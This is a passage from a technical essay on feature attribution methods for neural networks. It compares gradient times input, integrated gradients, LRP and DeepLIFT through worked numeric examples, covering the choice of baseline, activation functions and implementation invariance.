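Both inputs of the tanh network are 1, so the scores equal the derivatives, 0.03 for x₁ and 0.08 for x₂. These scores explain the output poorly. They add up to 0.11, while the output is 0.89, and they rank x₂ above x₁, the reverse of the leave-one-out order. The method effectively draws a tangent at the current input and follows it to an input of zero. The tangent is almost flat because tanh is almost flat at the current input, so it misses the steep part of the curve between 0 and 1.

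The same numbers correctly measure sensitivity. Increasing x₁ by 1% raises y by about 0.0003, increasing x₂ by 1% raises it by about 0.0008, and increasing both by 1% raises it by about 0.0011, which is 1% of the 0.11. It is a mistake to read the scores as shares of the 0.89, because the derivative at (1, 1) does not measure that quantity.

Multiplying by x_i also means that black pixels always get a score of zero if black is encoded as 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly detects a black ball on a white background, where the map can never highlight the ball. Maps made this way look sharper than plain gradients, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

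Gradient times input scores can also jump after a tiny change in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider one ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. For x just below 10, the output and the score for x are both zero. Just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but x gets a score of 10 and the bias gets −10.

They saw this in practice when they trained a network to detect short patterns inserted into random simulated DNA sequences. A pattern's importance should have risen gradually with how well it matched the model of that pattern. With gradient times input, it rose suddenly at a certain match strength and barely increased beyond that, so weak matches could receive too much importance.

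### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) looks at the whole range between "no input" and the present input instead of one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, first choose a baseline x̃, draw a straight line from it to the input x, and average the gradient along the line. If F is the function the network computes, the attribution of feature i is

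IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̃_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂x_i dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x̃_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x̃ + (k/m)(x − x̃))/∂x_i, for k = 1, …, m

The next table shows the derivatives of the tanh network along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

| α | Input | y | ∂y/∂x₁ | ∂y/∂x₂ |
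|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.446 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.697 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.809 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.862 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.891 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Gradient times input uses only the last row. Over most of the line, x₁ has the larger derivative, and the derivatives average 0.650 for x₁ and 0.241 for x₂. These averages are the IG scores because both inputs moved by 1. They add up to 0.891 and rank the inputs in the same order as leave-one-out. In the saturated ReLU network, both derivatives are 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so each input gets 0.5.

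Real networks may saturate less than these examples. On MNIST, Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one digit into another by erasing the pixels that each method scored as most typical of the original digit. IG did about as well as gradient times input, which they take as a sign that saturation is uncommon there. On one MNIST network with tanh neurons, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input came closer to leave-one-out than the other gradient-based methods. However, MNIST is an easy task, and neither result is strong evidence about larger networks.

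### Why the scores add up

The scores always sum to F(x) − F(x̃), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. To prove it, let φ(α) be the output at the point α along the line:

φ(α) = F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))

As α increases, each input i changes at the constant rate x_i − x̃_i. The chain rule gives

φ′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂F(x̃ + α(x − x̃))/∂x_i

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x̃). The right side becomes Σ_i IG_i(x), because the constant factors x_i − x̃_i can stay outside the integrals.

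Completeness also provides a check on the finite sum. With m = 10, the formula above gives 0.551 and 0.220 for the tanh network, a total that is 13% too low. With m = 100, the scores are 0.640 and 0.239, and the total is 1.3% too low. If the total is too far off, the sum needs more steps.

The proof needs F to be continuous. It still holds if F has kinks, such as the corner of ReLU, as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the attributions of a ReLU network coincide with those of softplus approximations to it. If the output neuron in the example uses a step function, however, F has a jump. The slope is zero on both sides of it, so IG gives both inputs zero, whereas LRP still divides the output of 1 between them.

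### Other paths

By the same proof, the scores have the same total for any path from the baseline to the input, such as a straight line or a path that raises the inputs one at a time.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0.746 | 0.145 | 0.891 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 0.459 | 0.432 | 0.891 |
| Straight line | 0.650 | 0.241 | 0.891 |

Whichever input changes first gets credit for the steep part of the output neuron's curve. Averaging the first two rows gives the Shapley values, 0.603 and 0.288.

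Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight-line path by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in both the baseline and the input, they should receive equal scores. Among single paths, only the straight line guarantees this. The argument doesn't rule out averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, which is also symmetric.

For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, IG attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective, since one can view x₁ as the bottleneck or say that the output needs both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues take the second view and consider it misleading to attribute the whole output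 to one input.

The 2017 paper also claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and they give four corrected versions, each with its own axioms. One version requires completeness, linearity (the attributions of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions), a score of zero for inputs the function does not depend on, and a condition called symmetric monotonicity. These theorems are useful to a reader who already accepts the axioms, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

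### What the baseline asks

The choice of baseline matters even more than the path, because it changes the total as well as its division.

| Baseline | Output there | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.650 | 0.241 | 0.891 |
| (0, 1) | 0.432 | 0.459 | 0 | 0.459 |
| (1, 0) | 0.746 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.862 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.029 |

Each row attributes a different change in the output, for the same network and input. The first row covers the full rise from 0 to 0.891. In the second and third rows only one input changes, so IG reproduces the leave-one-out drops. The last row covers the final rise from 0.862, and x₂ ranks first, as it did with gradient times input. The closer the baseline is to the input, the more the ranking reflects local sensitivity.

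A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input always scores zero. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients, so when the distance is zero, the product is zero whatever the gradients are.

*Beyond Attention* (2026) uses this property deliberately to explain a transformer that reads the composition of a person's microbiome. Each token, the unit that a transformer processes, is the sum of a learned vector, or embedding, for a bacterial species and another for its abundance. The baseline keeps the species embedding and replaces the abundance embedding with the one learned for "none". The species embedding therefore gets zero attribution, although the model uses it at every point of the path. The attribution measures only the effect of abundance,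 but a reader who did not know the baseline could easily mistake the zero for a finding that species do not matter.

### Baselines for images

Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for photographs because it shows no object and its class scores are close to zero. They warn that a near-zero score alone is not enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the alteration.

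More recent work criticizes the use of a black image, or zero, as the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the zero baseline "often pathological" because the scores conflate a feature's importance with its difference from zero. The straight-line path from a black image also starts with images unlike any in the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients. Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline can avoid some of this problem because the path starts closer to real images.

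*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured the effect of the baseline on 500 ImageNet photographs. On a test score called DiffID, where higher is better, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Changing only the baseline therefore nearly doubled the score. This result helps the paper's case for its own competing method, whose score varied by only 0.03 across the three baselines, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. The results don't establish that blurring is best in general, because they cover one network and one score.

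An average baseline may be a state that the physical system never reaches, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes. The paper's test case is Lorenz-63, a three-variable model of convection whose state moves around two separate lobes. With the mean as baseline, all three variables seemed unimportant near the centre, presumably because states there differ little from the mean.

Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines drawn from a reference distribution, usually the training data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews this line of research, this makes the scores more stable and less dependent on any single baseline. Someone still has to choose the distribution, and the scores now explain the difference between the output and its average over that distribution.

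### Baselines for words

Language models turn each token into an embedding before processing it, so IG needs a baseline embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended all zeros, even though this corresponds to no actual word. They reasoned that training gives unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero represents complete unimportance.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding, and the mean of all embeddings. It keeps the start, end and padding tokens the same in the baseline as in the input, so that they score zero. It also looks for a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores add up to the output itself.

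*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the best baseline depends on how the model was trained. The paper's own diffusion language model learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so the mask already represents missing information and is a natural baseline. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the previous ones, are not trained to treat any input this way, including zeros and padding. This argument weakens the 2017 advice for many current language models but does not offer a replacement.

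The argument is convincing for the two ends of the path. The paper also claims that the model was trained on the states between them, but this is more doubtful because a point halfway between the mask and a word corresponds to neither.

### A stated baseline or a hidden one

The need for a baseline should not count against IG, because gradient times input has one too. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that its baseline is all zeros, since it estimates what would happen if the inputs fell to zero. The objection that black is an odd reference for a photograph therefore also applies to gradient times input, and users can't change its baseline. The plain gradient has no baseline, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider a limitation because it describes the output at only one point.

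They suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For MNIST they used zeros, the background colour. For DNA they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled versions of the same sequence. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* also counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because it makes clear what question is being asked.

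This defence is persuasive as long as people report the baseline and have a reason for choosing it. An unexamined default of zeros is hardly better than a hidden baseline. LRP has no baseline to set, but Bach and colleagues also treat zero as the neutral state of every neuron when they require f(0) = 0.

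## Relevance written as a gradient with a changed slope

Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP, which divides an amount on its backward pass, can be written as a version of backpropagation, which multiplies slopes. Under the epsilon rule, an input's relevance equals its value times a modified gradient. This gradient follows the chain rule, except that each activation function contributes the ratio f(z)/z instead of its slope f′(z).

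The result covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and pooling layers, but not units that multiply two activations. The proof neglects ε and keeps the bias in the denominator z_j, so the bias receives a share of the relevance.

### The proof

Write M for the modified gradient of the output with respect to some quantity inside the network. It starts at 1 at the output and repeats the two steps of ordinary backpropagation, with one factor changed:

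M(z_j) = (f(z_j)/z_j) · M(a_j)

M(a_i) = Σ_j w_ij · M(z_j)

The claim is that R_i = a_i · M(a_i) for every unit. It holds at the output, where R = y and M = 1. Now suppose that it holds for all neurons j in some layer, so that R_j = a_j · M(a_j). For a unit i in the layer below, LRP gives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

= a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j/z_j) · M(a_j)

= a_i · Σ_j w_ij · M(z_j)

= a_i · M(a_i)

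The third line uses a_j = f(z_j). The claim therefore carries over from each layer to the one below, down to the inputs. If ε is too large to neglect, the same steps work with the factor f(z)/(z + ε·sign(z)).

For the tanh network, the calculation has the same layout as the one for the gradient in the previous section.

| Step | Towards x₁ | Towards x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the output | 1 | 1 |
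| Ratio at the output neuron, 0.891/1.426 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Weight into the output neuron, 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Ratio at the hidden neuron, 0.964/2 or 0.462/0.5 | 0.301 | 0.577 |
| Weight on the input, 2 or 0.5 | 0.602 | 0.289 |

Both inputs are 1, so the last row contains the LRP scores. The ordinary gradient, which uses slopes instead of the ratios, was 0.029 and 0.081.

The activation function f appears here, although the identity rule does not use it, because relevance is the product of a neuron's value and a coefficient. At the first hidden neuron, the relevance is 0.602 on both sides of the tanh, calculated as 0.964 × 0.625 after it and 2 × 0.301 before it. The identity rule keeps the product constant, so when the value changes from a to z, the coefficient must be multiplied by a/z. The result therefore depends on f through the activations of the forward pass, but it does not include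 the derivative of f.

Arras and colleagues prove this step separately in their 2025 comparison of language models. They write the activation as z · [f(z)/z] and treat the bracket as a constant. This doesn't change the neuron's output, but its derivative with respect to z becomes f(z)/z.

### Two linear models of one network

Holding every ratio at its current value turns the tanh network into a linear model, 0.602·x₁ + 0.289·x₂. Gradient times input comes from a different linear model, the tangent at (1, 1), which is 0.781 + 0.029·x₁ + 0.081·x₂. The two models agree at (1, 1) but can make very different predictions away from that point.

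| Input | Network | Tangent | Fixed ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| (1.1, 1) | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.951 |
| (1, 1.1) | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.920 |
| (0, 1) | 0.432 | 0.862 | 0.289 |
| (1, 0) | 0.746 | 0.810 | 0.602 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.781 | 0 |

The tangent is accurate close to the input and far off at zero. The model with fixed ratios is exact at (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its two terms add up to the output, but it predicts the effect of small changes to the input poorly. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the network's output by about 0.002, while the fixed ratios predict 0.060. Neither model accurately predicts the effect of setting a single input to zero, though the tangent is closer for x₂ and the fixed ratios are closer for x₁.

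Whether LRP counts as a gradient-based method depends partly on the definition. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, put it in a separate group because a pass with replaced slopes no longer computes the mathematical gradient. Ancona and colleagues call it gradient-based only for certain activation functions, and say they are not claiming that gradient-based methods are superior. M is generally not a derivative of the network's output, so it can't be relied on to predict the effect of a small change.

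### ReLU networks

For ReLU, the ratio of output to pre-activation and the slope are both 1 when the pre-activation is positive and both 0 when it is negative. The modified gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient, and LRP with a negligible ε gives the same scores as gradient times input.

*Not Just a Black Box* derived this in 2016 by following relevance through two consecutive layers. The middle neuron's activation appears in the denominator of one message and the numerator of the next, so it cancels and leaves a product of weights. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved it by induction over the layers, treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. Their proof covers max-pooling, where both methods follow only the largest activation in each pool.

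On a ReLU network, LRP therefore computes a derivative implicitly, and it shares the weaknesses of gradient times input. The jump in scores when a ReLU neuron with terms of 5 and −4.99 switched off is the same phenomenon as the jump from 0 to 10 that Shrikumar and colleagues described for gradient times input. In the saturated network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), both methods assign both inputs a score of zero at (1, 1). *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that LRP also has the same hidden baseline of zero.

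Given this equality, dividing by a small pre-activation seems less dangerous. A neuron with terms of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1 sends messages of 50 and −49. But a ReLU neuron with those terms has an activation of only 0.1, so its relevance is 0.1·M and its messages are 5·M and −4.9·M. The small denominator cancels, and the messages are large only if the gradient above the neuron is large. *Not Just a Black Box* notes that the gradient form removes the numerical instability, and Arras and colleagues consider it an advantage that this form needs no division or stabilizer.

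The equality no longer holds when ε is large, because the factor for an active neuron becomes z/(z + ε), which weakens the signal most where the pre-activation z is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied ε = 0.1 to ReLU networks and obtained scores that resembled gradient times input but were smoother.

Kindermans and colleagues also tested how multiplying by the input affects a heatmap. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits and added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Without noise, the LRP map was crisp, which they attributed partly to the black pixels being zero. The LRP map got worse as the noise increased, while the plain gradient map stayed fairly stable. They conclude that the rule assumes the whole input is signal.

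This preliminary comparison was made by eye and can be interpreted another way. A noisy pixel with a non-zero weight raises or lowers the logit, so a decomposition of the logit should give it a score. Kindermans and colleagues themselves accept that, for these networks, the scores are a valid decomposition of the function the network computes at that input. The noise makes the map harder to read without making it wrong about the network.

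### The average slope from zero

If f(0) = 0, the ratio has a simple meaning for any smooth activation function:

f(z)/z = (f(z) − f(0)) / (z − 0) = (1/z) · ∫₀^z f′(t) dt

LRP replaces the local slope of f with its average slope between 0 and z, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the neuron's point on the curve. For tanh at z = 2, the local slope is 0.07 and the average slope is 0.48. At z = 5, they are 0.0002 and 0.20. A saturated neuron still passes on a usable signal because the average includes the steep part of the curve near zero.

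If f is differentiable at zero, the ratio also stays bounded for small z, because it approaches f′(0) as z approaches zero. The step function in the earlier example has f(0) = 0, but it jumps at zero, so its ratio is 1/z for positive z and grows without limit as z approaches zero.

Integrated gradients also averages slopes, and for one kind of network the two averages coincide. Take a network with one hidden layer, a linear output, no biases and f(0) = 0:

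F(x) = Σ_j v_j · f(z_j), where z_j = Σ_i w_ij·x_i

On the straight line from zero to x, the pre-activation of hidden neuron j is α·z_j, so it moves from 0 to z_j at a constant rate. The IG score with a zero baseline is then

IG_i = x_i · Σ_j v_j·w_ij · ∫₀¹ f′(α·z_j) dα = x_i · Σ_j v_j·w_ij · f(z_j)/z_j

which is exactly the LRP score. For example, the network with ReLU inside and tanh outside reduces to tanh(2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂) for non-negative inputs, and both methods give 0.789 and 0.197. The Shapley values of that network are 0.744 and 0.242, so agreement between LRP and IG does not make their answer the only reasonable one.

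IG and LRP give different scores when the network has a second nonlinear layer. IG averages the product of the slopes along the path, whereas LRP averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages. In the all-tanh network, the first hidden neuron rises mostly early on the path, while the output neuron is still steep, so IG gives x₁ a higher score than LRP does. In effect, IG multiplies the first hidden activation, 0.964, by 0.67 and the second, 0.462, by 0.52. LRP multiplies both by 0.625. The scores are 0.650 and 0.241 for IG, and 0.602 and 0.289 for LRP.

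In ReLU networks without biases, however, the methods agree at any depth. Multiplying the input by α multiplies every pre-activation by α, so no neuron switches on or off along the path and the gradient is constant. With biases, neurons can switch along the path. In the saturated ReLU network above, IG gives each input 0.5 and LRP gives each zero.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that *Not Just a Black Box* introduced, measures the same kind of average slope from a baseline that the user chooses. It runs the network on the baseline as well as on the input and records the reference pre-activation z̄ of every neuron. The backward pass starts from the change in the output and divides it in proportion to the changes in each neuron's terms. Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores equal x_i − x̃_i times a modified gradient with the factor

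(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

This holds for DeepLIFT's original Rescale rule. They did not analyse a later alternative, the RevealCancel rule.

A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels in z − z̄. Koenen and Wright note that it therefore cannot absorb relevance, and the scores add up exactly to the change in the output. In the saturated ReLU network with a zero baseline, the hidden neuron goes from z̄ = 1 to z = −1 and its activation goes from 1 to 0, so the factor is 0.5. Each input gets 0.5, as with IG. The gradient gave two zeros for the neuron in the previous section that switched off when both inputs went from 0 to −1. DeepLIFT divides the 0.4 fall in the output into −0.13 and −0.27.

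DeepLIFT and LRP are identical when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because every reference value is then zero. For the tanh network, DeepLIFT therefore gives the same values as LRP, 0.602 and 0.289, which differ from IG's. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of IG, and the two correlated very highly in most of their tests.

The exception was a recurrent network with gates, which multiply activations. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). Its output is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), but the modified chain rule gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the change in output. *Not Just a Black Box* has a separate rule for products, which splits the joint effect equally and would give each input 0.5 here. The failure therefore comes from the simplified formula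 that Ancona and colleagues tested, and it is worth checking which version a program contains before using DeepLIFT on a gated network.

### When the activation function is not zero at zero

Sigmoid and softplus output a positive number at z = 0, and the ratio is then no longer an average slope. It splits into two parts:

f(z)/z = (f(z) − f(0))/z + f(0)/z

The first part is the average slope from zero to z. The second part does not depend on the slope and grows without limit as z approaches zero. The table shows the result for sigmoid.

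| z | sigmoid(z) | Slope at z | Average slope from 0 | Ratio f(z)/z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −4.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

At z = 0.1, the ratio of sigmoid's output to its input z is 21 times the slope. At z = −0.1 the ratio is negative, although the slope is positive everywhere. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has input terms of 2 and −1.9, and its relevance equals its activation of 0.525. The messages are then 10.5 and −10.0. If the first term falls to 1.8, the activation falls only to 0.475, but both messages change sign, to −8.6 and 9.0. A stabilizer limits the size of the messages but does not correct their signs.

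The error is smaller in the example network because none of its pre-activations is near zero. With sigmoids, the network's output is 0.818 at (1, 1) and 0.731 when both inputs are zero. LRP assigns all 0.818 to the inputs, 0.479 to x₁ and 0.339 to x₂. IG and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline divide only the rise of 0.087, and both assign 0.066 to x₁ and 0.021 to x₂. LRP also gives x₂ a larger share of the total, 41% compared with 24%, because 0.5 of the second hidden neuron's activation of 0.622 does not depend on x₂.

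With a negligible ε, an x₂ of 0.01 receives a relevance of 0.29, even though it barely affects the network. If x₂ is exactly zero, its term is zero and it receives no relevance.

*Not Just a Black Box* avoids the problem at the output by starting from the pre-activation of a final sigmoid. This also helps DeepLIFT, but for a different reason. If y = sigmoid(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 0.5. If both inputs are 100, each gets 0.25, because the output can rise by at most 0.5 and that rise is split between them. Explaining the sum x₁ + x₂ instead gives each of them 100.

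### The test with four activation functions

Ancona and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus and checked how well each method's scores predicted the effect of removing pixels. They drew a hundred random sets of n pixels from an image, zeroed one set at a time, and computed the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the removed pixels' scores. They repeated this for values of n from one pixel to about 80% of the image and averaged the correlations over a thousand images.

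With ReLU, the curves for LRP and gradient times input were the same, consistent with the proof. With sigmoid and softplus, LRP failed, and its heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels. Ancona and colleagues suspect that the very large ratios at small z are the cause, which fits the numbers above. The scores must have been wrong relative to one another, not merely too large in total, because multiplying them all by a constant would leave the correlation unchanged.

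*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats the finding correctly but explains it by saying that LRP was designed only for ReLU and tanh. The condition Bach and colleagues stated in 2015 was broader and already excluded sigmoid and softplus.

Sigmoids are still common as gates in recurrent networks. Ancona and colleagues mention that LRP has given interesting results in these networks when researchers changed the rule for products and did not propagate relevance through the problematic functions. With these changes, LRP no longer fits the modified chain rule.

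### GELU and SiLU

Most current language models use GELU or SiLU, either alone or as part of a gate. Each is the pre-activation times a number between 0 and 1:

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Dividing by z leaves Φ(z) for GELU and sigmoid(z) for SiLU. Sigmoid causes no trouble in this role because SiLU itself is zero at zero. The derivatives have an extra term:

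GELU′(z) = Φ(z) + z·φ(z)

SiLU′(z) = sigmoid(z) + z·sigmoid(z)·(1 − sigmoid(z))

where φ is the normal density. The extra term measures how the multiplier itself changes with z, and LRP leaves it out.

| z | GELU ratio | GELU slope | SiLU ratio | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.12 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
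| 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 1.09 |

The ratio is always positive, while the slope is negative where the curve falls. Neither choice is right for every term. The earlier section's GELU neuron, with terms of −1.5 and 0.5, has z = −1 and an activation of −0.159.

| Term | Change in activation due to the term (leave-one-out) | Term × ratio (LRP) | Term × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.504 | −0.238 | 0.125 |
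| 0.5 | −0.058 | 0.079 | −0.042 |

LRP gives the large term the correct sign and the small term the wrong one. The slope does the reverse, and its error on the large term is much bigger. IG with a zero baseline gives the same scores as LRP here, by the one-layer result, so it also gives the small term the wrong sign.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) say that LRP assumes ReLU and give GELU's negative outputs as a reason to modify it. The epsilon rule does not need this assumption. The paper's general propagation formula, unlike the identity rule, contains the derivative of the layer. For a single activation function, it would multiply the relevance by z·f′(z)/f(z). This factor is 1 for an active ReLU neuron, but for GELU at z = −1 it is −0.53, so the relevance would change sign and shrink by almost half. Using the formula for every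 layer would give gradient times input.

Recent work on language models uses the identity rule or its equivalent. *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the internal components that produce a behaviour, applies the rule to the activation functions of GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) builds on RelP and treats the effect of SiLU as a constant multiplier.

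*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) arrives at a similar factor in a different way. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope with Φ(z/τ) for GELU and sigmoid(z/τ) for SiLU, where τ is an adjustable temperature. These factors equal the LRP ratios at τ = 1, and raising τ moves them towards 0.5. For ReLU it also uses Φ(z/τ), so neurons just below the threshold still pass back some signal, whereas they pass back nothing under LRP or the gradient.

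## Networks that compute the same function but get different relevance

LRP divides a given amount of relevance at a neuron the same way whatever the activation function, even though changing that function changes what the network computes. Implementation invariance is a separate property. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs agree for every input, and they require an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions, even if the networks' internal steps differ. Gradients and IG meet this requirement, but LRP in general does not.

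Two networks that compute the same function F have the same gradients, because a derivative is the limit of (F(x + h) − F(x))/h as h shrinks to zero, and this expression contains only the network's outputs. Backpropagation computes the derivative layer by layer, but the chain rule guarantees the same result for any equivalent set of layers. Integrated gradients (IG) averages derivatives of F along a line from the baseline to the input, so for a given input it depends only on F and the baseline. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value also use only outputs.

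According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP and DeepLIFT can assign different relevance in networks that compute the same function because they replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. But their formula for this has only one intermediate quantity, whose changes cancel, so the chain rule holds in that case. DeepLIFT can fail in this way only when there are at least two inputs, because a single input always receives the whole change in the output. With two inputs, the layers can affect how DeepLIFT divides that change.

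### The tanh network rewritten with sigmoids

A tanh neuron is a sigmoid neuron with different weights and a bias:

tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1

The two hidden neurons of the example network can therefore use sigmoid without any change in the output:

y = tanh(2·sigmoid(4·x₁) + 2·sigmoid(x₂) − 2)

At (1, 1), the output neuron's pre-activation is 1.964 + 1.462 − 2 = 1.426, as before, and y is again 0.891.

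| Method | Scores with tanh hidden neurons | Scores with sigmoid hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.029 and 0.081 | 0.029 and 0.081 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.650 and 0.241 | 0.650 and 0.241 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 0.602 and 0.289 | 0.602 and 0.289 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.602 and 0.289 | 1.227 and 0.913 |

In the sigmoid version, the bias of −2 has a relevance of −1.249, and the inputs' scores are correspondingly larger. x₁'s share of the inputs' total falls from 68% to 57%. It is fair to object to this example because Bach and colleagues excluded sigmoid in 2015 by requiring f(0) = 0, but LRP can also violate implementation invariance in networks without sigmoids.

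### The pair of ReLU networks

Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair of networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

Network A subtracts 1 after the first hidden neuron, and network B subtracts it before. The inputs to their outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output zero, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1), both output 1.

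| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases receive nothing | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases keep their share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In the fourth row, LRP divides all of a neuron's relevance among its inputs. The output neuron of A has input terms of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so its relevance of 1 becomes 1.5 and −0.5. In B the terms are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the same relevance of 1 becomes 2 and −1. The hidden neuron then passes all of its 2 to x₁ because its bias receives no relevance.

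The difference disappears if the bias stays in the denominator. LRP then gives 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias in both networks. This is because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, the epsilon rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks and so depends only on the function. The ReLU pair is therefore a counterexample to the implementation invariance of some versions of LRP, but not of the standard epsilon rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly states that LRP is implementation-invariant only for standard rules on specific families of architectures.

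An earlier paper on IG, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), compared five methods on two equivalent networks at the input (1, 1). Only IG gave both networks the same scores, and LRP and DeepLIFT were among the four that did not.

The z⁺ rule, which divides relevance only among positive terms, can fail much more badly. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests it on VGG19, an image network, modified so that some image regions have no connection to the explained output and should therefore score zero. The paper inserts a layer that carries a signal from these regions through two neurons whose contributions cancel, which leaves the output unchanged. But the z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution, so nearly all the attribution moves to the disconnected regions.

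For example, if the real evidence contributes 1 and the inserted neurons contribute 99 and −99, the z⁺ rule sends 99% of the relevance to the inserted signal. With the epsilon rule, the two large messages cancel when they reach their common source. The inserted layer is artificial, and the test does not measure how often training produces such cancellation.

### Regrouping a product

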